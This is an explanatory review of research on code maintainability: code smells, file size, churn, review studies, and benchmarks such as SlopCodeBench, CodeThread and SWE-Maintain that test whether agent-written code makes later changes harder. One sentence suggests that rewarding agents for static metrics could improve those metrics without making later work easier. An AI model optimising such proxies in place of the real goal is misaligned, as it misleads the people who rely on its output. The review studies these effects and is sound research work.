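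Researchers hired six professional developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on one system and then repeat them on another. Each developer worked for three to four weeks, while a plug-in recorded how many seconds they spent on each file. The researchers then tested whether 12 types of code smell explained the time spent on each file. One was *Feature Envy*, where a piece of code mostly uses data from another part of the program.

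| Factors in the model, besides developer, system and round | Variation in effort explained (adjusted $R^2$) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 12 code smells | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| 12 code smells, file size | 0.42 |
| File size, number of changes | 0.58 |
| 12 code smells, file size, number of changes | 0.58 |

None of the 12 code smells was associated with significantly more effort once the model included file size and the number of changes. One, *Refused Bequest*, where a class makes little use of what it inherits from another, was associated with less effort. Smells seemed to matter when the model left out file size, but files with smells were on average twice as long as those without, and longer files took more work.

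The number of changes is a questionable control. It counts the commits that touched a file, and the developers had to commit at least once a day, so a file that took longer would collect more commits for that reason alone. Also, if bad structure forces a developer to redo work, the extra commits are part of the effort it causes, and adjusting for them hides that effort. But adjusting for file size alone removed most of the effect. It halved the estimate for Feature Envy, leaving a result too weak to stay statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 smells at once.

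In the full model, a file twice as long took about 50% more maintenance time, even with the same number of changes. This gives some support to the view that the extra code AI tools produce adds maintenance work, even if each line is no worse than before.

Sjøberg and colleagues also tested churn as a measure of effort. Among modified files, its correlation with time spent was 0.59, compared with 0.36 in an earlier study of bug fixes. Churn is therefore a moderate guide to work developers have already done, but these correlations don't show how much effort the resulting code will take to change next year.

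The study had only six developers and used small systems of 5,000 to 27,000 lines. It included only one type of duplication, repeated code in the branches of a condition, and found just nine cases. It therefore can't show whether a second date parser in another file would slow anyone down. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a more recent review of 38 studies, still finds inconsistent evidence that smells have an independent effect on measured effort.

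### Code Red and the size of files

The most quoted figures on the cost of bad code are much more dramatic. In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) analyzed 30,737 files from 39 private codebases. They scored each file from 1 to 10 on Code Health, a metric that combines several code smells, including duplication. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that computes this metric, and all the codebases belonged to CodeScene users. Borg is affiliated with a Swedish research institute and Lund University.

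| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of files | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per issue | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |

The worst files had 15 times as many defects as the healthy ones, and developers took 124% longer to resolve an issue in them. But neither comparison adjusts for file size. If the worst files were also 15 times as long, they would have the same number of defects per line as the healthy files. Tornhill and Borg found only a weak correlation between the number of added lines and resolution time (0.13, against −0.58 for Code Health), but the number of lines added to a file is not the same as its length.

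The times are also less direct than those of Sjøberg and colleagues. They run from when a developer marks an issue as in progress to the commit that refers to it, so they include nights, meetings and other work. If a commit changes several files, each file gets the full time. A healthy file edited alongside a bad one would then seem slow to change too, so the reported difference could be smaller than the true one.

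Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that repeated bug fixing may have made the files bad. Or a file at the core of a program may be complex and change often because of what it does. To show that poor structure causes the extra work, a study would have to compare versions of the same code, as Sjøberg and colleagues did, or change the structure experimentally.

The two studies are compatible. Both find that developers spend longer on files with structural problems, and Sjøberg and colleagues find that file length accounts for most of the difference. Very bad files may still be costly for reasons other than length. Code Red's worst category covers only one file in ninety, so the four small systems Sjøberg and colleagues studied may have contained few such files. In *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006) found that complexity measures correlated with failures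 in five Microsoft systems, but that no single set of measures predicted failures best in all five.

### Which measures can stand in for cost?

| Measure | Can stand in for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Risk of missed fixes | The copies need to change together, and developers may not know about all of them |
| Relative churn | Risk of defects | The comparison is within one project, between releases, and allows for experiments |
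| Code size | Time needed for later changes | The versions compared do the same job, and the count covers the whole program |
| Complexity and code smells | A guide to which files deserve inspection | The comparison adjusts for size |

Code size is the best-supported measure of maintenance effort, but a developer can shorten every file by splitting it, without reducing the total amount of code. The shortest version also isn't always the easiest to maintain, since deleting a useful check saves lines too.

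During training, a program can't compute churn until weeks after an agent submits its change. It can count duplication immediately, but nobody can be sure then whether the code for bank dates and the code for invoice dates will ever need to change together.

All these conditions come from studies of human maintainers. In CodeThread, a benchmark for coding agents, static metrics did not explain why agents failed. Rewarding agents for better static metrics could therefore improve those metrics without making later work easier.

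## Does agent-written code make later changes harder?

Static metrics only roughly predict how hard code will be to change later, so several research teams have measured this directly. They have an agent change a program, then assign another task on the same code and record how it turns out. The most informative experiments run the later task on both the agent's code and code that people wrote.

### SlopCodeBench

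*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight *checkpoints*, for 196 in total. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet a new requirement at each later one. Each later checkpoint starts a fresh session with no record of how the agent wrote the existing code. The agent never sees the hidden tests or their results.

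In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files, then also in JavaScript and C++, and by the last checkpoint in Go, Rust and Java as well. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent has to choose a structure without knowing the later requirements.

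Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decline. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of source lines (SLOC):

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}.$$

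Suppose the accounting program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_date`, with a check for empty text | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| `import_statement` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `import_invoices` | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only `import_invoices` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96/130, or 0.74. If an agent handles a new kind of invoice by adding two branches and 17 lines to that function, its mass rises to 14 × 9 = 126 and erosion rises to 126/160, or 0.79. If the agent instead splits the original function into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, even if the split doesn't make sense.

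*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{clone lines}|}{\text{all lines}}.$$

Flagged lines match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Clone lines repeat the structure of other code. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 clone lines, including 10 that are both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

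### How the agents' programs changed

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That measure is strict because it includes the tests from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint in that problem.

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (one model's path through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one trajectory, the `main()` function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handles each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. Duplication, which rose by 96%, accounts for almost all of the growth in verbosity. The density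 of the flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories on GitHub.

| | Human repositories | All agent checkpoints | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

On average, agents' programs were 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human ones. GPT 5.5 came considerably closer to the human figures than the average model. Erosion had fallen in OpenAI's models since GPT 5.2 Codex, which scored 0.73, but had risen in Anthropic's, from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. The study predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders on FrontierCode 2.0, so its figures may not describe the best current agents.

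The comparison of trends is less reliable than the comparison of levels. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as between sampled commits in the human repositories. But a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the human samples come from maintained projects, some with over two million lines, where any proportion changes slowly. The direction of change also differs less than the speed. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories, compared with 75.5% for the agents, and erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories.

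### Asking for better code

In the standard prompt, Orlanski and colleagues told the agents only to satisfy the specification completely and keep a list of dependencies. Some of the poor structure may therefore have arisen because the prompt didn't mention structure. To test this, they tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed habits to avoid, such as needless checks and very large functions, and the other included an instruction to plan before coding.

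The list of habits lowered average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and verbosity by 28% to 36%. With this prompt, GPT 5.5 averaged 0.21 on both measures, below the human average for erosion and close to it for verbosity.

However, the rate of decline hardly changed. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the list of habits ended with better code than it started with. The two prompts also raised costs by 12% on average. With the list of habits, GPT 5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%, a loss of 11 checkpoints out of 196. Of the other two models, one lost none and the other lost three. Working on quality may have taken effort away from passing tests, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but differences this small could also come from chance.

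### Did the poor structure cause the later failures?

The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Factors other than the decline in structure could have contributed to these changes. Later checkpoints can require harder features, such as searching by the grammatical structure of code instead of its text. The program is also larger by then, so the agent has more to read. If an agent crashes partway through a problem, all the remaining checkpoints score zero.

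Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several properties of the code at one checkpoint predicted results at the next:

| Property of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of cloned code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will succeed, and only weakly predicts how much it will cost. Program size predicts both better, much as Sjøberg and colleagues found with human developers. Even the figures for size are hard to interpret, because programs grow with each checkpoint and so would be larger by the time the tasks get harder. Isolating the effect of structure would require running the same later checkpoint from a better-structured program with the same behaviour.

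### SWE-Milestone

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by running the same tasks in two ways. It groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 larger tasks, called milestones. In one mode, the agent starts each milestone from the developers' code. In the other, it works through the milestones in order, building on its own code.

Models scored above 80% when they started from the developers' code, but the best score when they built on their own code was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Harder milestones can't explain the drop, because both modes use the same milestones. However, an agent working through a whole sequence also has to compress its growing record of earlier work, so the two modes differ in more than the code.

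The score combines *recall*, the share of new tests that the agent gets to pass, with *precision*, which penalises breaking old tests:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones (fewer than 2%) has a precision of 18/118, or 0.15, and scores 0.26 despite perfect recall.

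The large fall therefore comes mostly from broken behaviour. Agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate as the sequences went on, but they also kept breaking old ones, and the unrepaired faults spread to later milestones. Deng and colleagues call this accumulating technical debt. In Pan and colleagues' terms, it could be inherited test failures, code debt (code that passes its tests but is harder to build on), or both.

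### CodeThread

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) compares human code with agent code that passes its tests. It takes tasks from four existing benchmarks and adds a step before each one, using a method called CodeThread.

The researchers first removed the code inside some of the repository's functions, leaving only their names and parameters. An agent then rewrote the functions from a written description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and failed the tests of the benchmark task, which meant the task still had to be done. The same agent then attempted that task twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the original human version.

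The table shows the change in the *resolve rate*, the percentage of tasks solved, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks common to all four models. The task counts and the bottom row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
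| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points. It did not fall for GPT-5 on two benchmarks or for Claude and MiniMax on FeatBench. Every figure in the Multilingual row is a difference of only one task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point fall on FeatBench is a difference of only two. Across all the shared tasks, GPT-5 solved as many on agent code as on human code. On average, the four models' resolve rate fell by 5.5 points, from 51.2% to 45.8%.

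Patel and colleagues also examined the cases with a split outcome, where the agent solved the task on one version of the code but not the other. There were 454 of these in the full set of tasks, and the agent succeeded on the human-written version in 64.3% of them, which is too many to be chance. But it succeeded on the agent-written version in the other 35.7%, which suggests that many individual outcomes depend on luck or on details that favour either version.

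### Why agents failed more often on agent code

A regression on 405 of the split outcomes found that the agent's functions were not more complex or longer than the human ones when the human code did better. None of the four static metrics from the first step helped predict which version would do better.

What did help was a change in how the agent's functions checked their input or handled errors. When a function had such a change, the odds that human code would do better were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Suppose the original `parse_date` raises an error when it meets an impossible date, and an agent restores it like this:

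```python
def parse_date(text):
    try:
        day, month, year = text.split("/")
        return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
    except ValueError:
        return None
```

If no test covers impossible dates, this version passes. The next task might be to list every invoice with an invalid date. An agent that follows the usual Python approach would catch the error where the import calls `parse_date`, but the error never reaches that point, so the list stays empty. The function is short and simple, so it would score well on a complexity metric.

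This explanation accounts for only part of the gap. A language model decided which functions had such a change, though a human who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 48. The regression as a whole explains little of the variation in outcomes. When Patel and colleagues had a model trace individual failures, it attributed only 20.6% of them to the changed behaviour and judged 74.4% unrelated. The researchers leave the causes of those failures to future work.

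It is debatable whether such a change is a maintainability problem. Returning nothing for an impossible date isn't necessarily worse than raising an error. But developers who were building on the original behaviour wrote the tests for the later task, so the agent's code does worse on them because it breaks an unwritten convention in the project. That is a real drawback in an existing project, but better tests could remove much of it.

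CodeThread also gives agents few chances to make structural mistakes. The functions already have names, parameters and places in the files, and the description can include the implementation steps. An agent that only fills in functions has little opportunity to duplicate code, for example by writing a second date parser.

### SWE-Maintain

Pan and colleagues arranged their 300 tasks into 100 *episodes*, each with three changes to the same repository in their original order. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' patches and once on top of its own earlier changes. Five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

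The table shows how results changed when agents built on their own code, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. In the last column, a task counts only if all the tests from earlier tasks also pass.

| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved, earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
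| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

Agents succeeded less often on new tasks when they built on their own code, in all ten combinations of system and model. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When agents succeeded both with and without their own code, they used only about 3% more tokens with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference should have been larger if agent code made later work slower without making it fail.

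In about two thirds of the pairs, the agent's earlier code already failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of the tasks built on such code ended with every test passing. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the tests were hidden, so the agent couldn't see the failures, and nobody asked it to repair them. In 28% of these cases, the agent had made no valid change at the previous task, so the later task started without a feature it should have had. In a project that adds each task's tests to the repository, the next agent could see most of these faults and fix them.

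One episode shows how an inherited failure can also hurt the next task. The agent had to write a function that reads a list of file changes from a piece of text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept text in another part of the same program. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own, it reused its earlier line-splitting code. Maintainers normally want this kind of reuse, but here it repeated the fault and the agent failed again.

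### What happens when the inherited code passes

The bottom row of the table is the most direct test of code debt because it removes the inherited failures. The loss disappears in that row, so there is no sign that agent code is harder to build on when it works. Pan and colleagues conclude that working agent code is as good a starting point for the next agent as the developers' own, and that the results rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point.

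That limit applies only to the last column. For solving the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points, and the interval includes losses of up to 3.8 points. The two columns differ because agents that solved the new task broke earlier behaviour less often when they built on their own code. The study doesn't explain why.

The comparison may also slightly favour agent code. Both settings start the first task of each episode from identical code, so their results on that task should be the same. But the setting that later uses the agent's own code did 1.8 points better (0.0 to 3.7). This may be chance, but if something about the runs favoured that setting throughout, the bottom row would be closer to +0.9 and −2.9.

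Individual cases show that code debt does occur. In one episode, an agent had to make a scheduling program work with version 3 of Python, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined that name once for the whole file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    _number_types = (int, float)
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead changed only the few places that the task required, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the project added later used both `xrange` and `_number_types`. The agent's version defined neither name, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. The example is a little unfair to the agent, since developers working on its code would probably not have used undefined names. But the agent's change has the same kind of fault as a warning that bypasses `LOG_WARNING()`. Both work now but leave the next author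 without something the whole program needs.

Pan and colleagues looked for properties that might predict such cases, including the size of the agent's change, the complexity of its code and the number of other parts that depended on it. None was associated with failure on the next task, but there were only 36 such failures. Simpler code was associated with more cases in which agents succeeded only on their own version. Success was also more likely when the earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

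### Do CodeThread and SWE-Maintain conflict?

The overall losses in the two studies are almost identical, at 5.5 and 5.6 points, but CodeThread's figure comes only from code that passed its tests. It should therefore be compared with the bottom row of SWE-Maintain, where the loss disappears.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain, bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier step | Refilling emptied functions | One or two real changes |
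| Agent code included | Passes old tests, next task still unsolved | Same |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Repositories | 78, in 10 languages | 50, in Python, median 1,744 lines |
| Runs per version | 1 | 1 |
| Change on agent code | −5.5 points | +2.7 points; −1.1 for the new task alone |

With only one run per task, individual outcomes are unreliable, but most of that noise averages out across hundreds of tasks. By a rough calculation, CodeThread's average has a sampling error of about ±2 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

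The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain may differ partly because their later tasks are not equally connected to the earlier ones. In CodeThread, the later task involves the functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of later tasks change a file that an earlier task also changed, and more than a quarter don't depend on the earlier behaviour. If agent code lowers scores by 5.5 points where the tasks overlap and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss would be about 3.4 points. SWE-Maintain's interval for solving the new task includes that figure, but its interval for the stricter measure does not.

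Pan and colleagues also checked that later instructions didn't depend on implementation details of the developers' earlier changes. Patel and colleagues describe no such check. Tasks that rely on an unwritten convention, such as which error a function raises, are therefore probably more common in CodeThread, and agents do worse on that kind of detail.

The results also depend on the models and repositories. CodeThread's results range from no loss with GPT-5 to a loss of 9.6 points with GLM 4.7, so two other models could easily give a different average. Its most consistent large losses came on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks require longer changes across several files in professional codebases. An agent can read most of a 1,744-line program before editing and would probably find a second date parser there, but it might miss one in a program a hundred times larger.

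Both studies may miss code debt because they keep only code that passed its tests. If agents that break old behaviour also tend to structure code badly, removing the failures also removes much of the bad structure. The tasks that remain in SWE-Maintain are easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents fully resolved 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the removed tasks. CodeThread's filter also seems strict, since the paper's appendix has results for only 754 of the 1,377 tasks with MiniMax M2.5 and 704 with GLM 4.7, although Patel and colleagues say the filter keeps a large majority.

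The results are compatible if working agent code has little effect on the next agent in a small program, but lowers its score by a few points in a larger one when the next task touches the same functions. Neither study supports Pan and colleagues' stronger advice that practitioners protect later maintenance by keeping tests passing rather than by reviewing agent code for structure. Their episodes end after two further tasks. A second date parser causes no extra work until someone changes the date format, which will rarely happen in an episode of three small changes.

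### When people extend the code

In all these experiments, agents make the later changes. Patel and colleagues considered adding human developers but would have had to recruit many. Long or repetitive code might hinder human maintainers more than agents because humans read more slowly, or it might hinder them less because they know the project's conventions.

*Echoes of AI*, a trial by Borg and colleagues, had developers write code with or without an AI assistant, then had other developers extend it. It found no significant difference in how the later work went. This is some evidence that using an assistant doesn't make later changes much harder, but a null result can't exclude a small effect. The developers who used an assistant could also correct its code as they went, and an autonomous agent trained only to pass tests may produce different code.

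*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, registered study comparing agent and human code, which has no results yet. Agents will redo fixes that humans made before 2021. The study will compare the agent and human fixes mainly with static metrics, which in both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain did not predict when agent code would make the next task fail.

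## Can a reviewer judge long-term maintainability from a single change?

Static metrics did little to predict which agent code would make the next task fail, but an experienced reader may notice things that a metric can't measure. Many projects already rely on such readers to review pull requests. However, a reviewer usually sees a change once, before anyone has tried to build on it.

Some of the information a reviewer needs to judge long-term maintainability is in the changed lines, and some is elsewhere in the repository. The rest doesn't exist yet, because it depends on what changes people will ask for later.

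### Reviewing the second date parser

Suppose the author who pasted the date parser submits the invoice import for review. Among other additions, the reviewer sees this:

```diff
invoices.py
+def read_invoice_date(text):
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
+    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The changed lines look fine. The function has a clear name, no branches and the same layout as the rest of the project. A strict reviewer might ask for a comment stating the expected date format, but nothing in these lines is a reason to reject the change.

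*The rest of the repository* contains `parse_date`. A reviewer who wrote that function will probably remember it, but anyone else needs a reason to search for it. Searching for the new function's name won't find the original. Searching for `split("/")` will, though it would miss a parser that did the same job through a library. The repository also contains the code that calls a changed function. If a rewritten function returns nothing instead of raising an error, as in the kind of case Patel and colleagues found, the reviewer can see the new behaviour in the diff but has to read the calling code to learn whether anything relies on the old behaviour.

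*Later requests* determine whether the copy ever matters. No search can reveal whether the bank and the suppliers will change their date formats together, so the reviewer has to guess. Suppose that sharing one parser takes five minutes of extra work now. If both formats later change together, the forgotten copy costs two hours. If only one changes, splitting the shared parser costs half an hour. The expected costs in minutes are then

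$$\text{copy} = 120\,p_{\text{both}}, \qquad \text{share} = 5 + 30\,p_{\text{one}}.$$

If each kind of change has a 10% chance, the copy adds an expected 12 minutes of work and sharing adds 8, so the reviewer should ask for one parser. If the chance of a joint change is only 5%, the copy adds an expected 6 minutes and becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely from a diff, but a colleague who deals with the bank may know that a new format is coming.

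### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers pay attention to maintainability. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They separated functional defects, which can make a program fail, from *evolvability* defects, which mainly make code harder to understand, modify or extend. About three quarters of the findings were evolvability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. A second researcher independently classified 95 findings and agreed with the first on 82% of them.

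In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code during review, and again about 75% concerned maintainability. Counting changes is a useful check on counting comments, because developers disregarded between 7% and 35% of the review comments. The study covers only two projects, ConQAT and GROMACS. Beller and colleagues considered more than 30 that claimed to review code, but rejected most of them because they did not review every change. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviews were less about defects than people expected, even though finding defects was the main reason for doing them.

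These studies didn't count the problems that reviewers missed, so the 75% doesn't measure the share of maintainability problems that reviewers catch. The figure also depends on what happens before the review. The company's developers had already tried out their code and the students had run unit tests, which removed some functional defects. Better testing would raise the maintainability share further even if the reviewers' skill stayed the same.

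Much of what reviewers raise is visible in the changed lines. In the open-source projects, the most common changes were to code comments (20%) and identifier names (10%). At the company, roughly a third of the evolvability defects concerned documentation, which includes names and comments, and another tenth concerned layout.

The remaining 55% at the company concerned structure, and finding some of those defects required knowledge of the wider program. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe *solution approach* defects, where the author should have solved the problem differently, for example by using an existing function instead of writing a new one. The second date parser is one of these. Mäntylä and Lassenius also found semantic duplication, where two pieces of code do the same job in different ways, so human reviewers do sometimes catch such duplicates.

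But those reviewers had favourable conditions. Most belonged to the author's team and worked in the same area of the code. They read the changes in advance, and most meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes. At the company that set out to double its output with AI, nearly a third of pull requests eventually had no human review.

### How far experts agree

If maintainability were easy to see, experts would mostly give the same code the same rating. *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) collected 1,976 ratings from 70 professionals and obtained at least three valid ratings for each of 519 Java classes. The raters responded to five statements on a four-point scale. Four were about readability, clarity of meaning, complexity and size, and the last was "Overall, this code is maintainable."

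When two experts rated the same class, they differed on at least one statement 73.4% of the time, though a difference of one point was enough to count. In 17.2% of the pairs, the differences added up to more than five points, or over one point per statement on average. One pair differed by 13 points out of a possible 15. The class they rated had both simple and complex methods, unhelpful variable names and good documentation, so each expert could find support for their view.

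Experts from the same group generally disagreed with each other roughly as much as participants overall. Schnappinger and colleagues found one exception, a company where large differences occurred in only 9.9% of pairs. They couldn't tell whether this agreement came from experience with the same kind of software or from personal preferences. In the dissertation *Empirical Software Evolvability*, Mäntylä found that people's role in the organization and whether they owned the code affected their evaluations, while education and work experience did not.

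Agreement also seems to depend on what the experts have to decide. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) cites an earlier experiment by Mäntylä in which people agreed fairly well about simple code smells but poorly about whether to refactor the code. Deciding whether to merge a change is more like deciding whether to refactor, which may partly explain why METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

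Asking several reviewers reduces the influence of any one person's taste. Schnappinger and colleagues combined the ratings of each class into a most probable verdict, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. But experts can agree and still be wrong about how much work the code will cause. The 70 raters also judged each class in isolation, seeing only its code and location in the project, so they could not have noticed a second date parser in another file. Schnappinger and colleagues point out that this setup excludes duplication across classes and coupling, which is how strongly classes depend on each other.

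### Do the ratings predict later work?

A direct test would have reviewers rate many changes when they are merged, then measure how much extra work each one causes over the following years. Such a test is hard to find in the published research. Schnappinger and colleagues prepared for a similar one. They defined maintainability as the estimated future effort of maintaining a class, and included some older releases so that researchers could later compare the ratings with the effort developers actually spent, but they left that comparison to future work.

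The closest evidence concerns whole programs. Yamashita and Counsell used the same four equivalent systems and maintenance project as Sjøberg and colleagues. Two experienced engineers had already ranked the systems from most maintainable (1) to least (4).

| System | First engineer | Second engineer | Rank after the work | Hours per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 57 and 110 |
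| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 131 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 64 and 54 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 63 |

The rank after the work reflects both hours and defects. The table includes only the first system each developer worked on, because developers took about half as long on their second.

Both engineers chose System A as the best, but it came third. System C, which one engineer ranked third and the other last, came first. When Yamashita and Counsell merged the two rankings and sorted the systems into high, medium and low maintainability, the engineers' verdict was right for two of the four systems. The paper reports this as a kappa of 0.50, but 0.50 is the share of matches. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and with that correction it would be 0.20. Counting code smells alone gave the right category for three systems, probably because the count largely reflected size.

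These findings are tentative because they rest on only six observations. One developer needed 57 hours for System A and another needed 110. If the faster developer alone had worked on it, System A would have taken about as many hours as System C.

The engineers' written comments were more useful than their rankings. They wrote that small changes to System C might be easy but extending it significantly was unrealistic, and that System A was likely to be the most maintainable if the extensions were not too large. The tasks were small or medium-sized, so the comment about System C was consistent with what happened. The engineers' judgment depended on the size of future changes, and neither a ranking nor a decision to merge can record that condition.

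A reviewer who knows more about the existing code still can't be sure how maintainable a change will be. *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner) tested 12 metrics of how classes relate to one another, including four about duplication, against the maintenance history of three large open-source Java projects. None reliably predicted maintenance effort. Each metric was associated with more effort in some periods and less in others, even within the same project.

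This doesn't show that duplication is harmless, because Gregor and colleagues measured effort as the number of lines that developers revised. That measure leaves out the time someone spends looking for a forgotten copy, and it misses the lines that should have been revised in copies nobody found. But the result does suggest that reviewers should be careful about forecasting from a duplication figure unless they have checked how well such forecasts have worked recently in their own project.

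### Redundancy in agents' pull requests

Reviewers may also react differently to code from an agent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared pull requests by agents and humans in popular Python projects. To measure redundancy, they used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, or vector, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors even if their wording differs. The score of a pull request $P$ is

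$$\text{score}(P) = \max_{f\,\in\,\text{new}}\;\max_{g\,\in\,\text{existing}}\;\cos\big(v(f), v(g)\big),$$

where $v(f)$ is the vector of function $f$ and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in almost the same direction. For the invoice import, the program would compare `read_invoice_date` with every function already in the project and should find that `parse_date` is the closest. That similarity becomes the score of the whole pull request, unless another new function resembles an existing one even more. Huang and colleagues first tried to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

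In 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average redundancy score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans, a ratio of 1.87. In the wider set of projects, agents added 23.8 lines of code on average and humans 23.0, and few changes by either group were complex. A reviewer who read only the diffs would have had little reason to suspect more redundancy from the agents.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A pull request with more new functions has more chances of a high score, because the score depends only on the closest match. The averages are also surprisingly low for a search through a whole project, which may mean that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap could exist because agents' pull requests added new functions more often. Similar functions also aren't always duplicates, since a date parser and a time parser may have very similar vectors.

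Huang and colleagues used another model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work contained more neutral language, joy and sadness than comments on human work, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They conclude that plausible-looking code leads reviewers to overlook redundancy, so technical debt builds up unnoticed.

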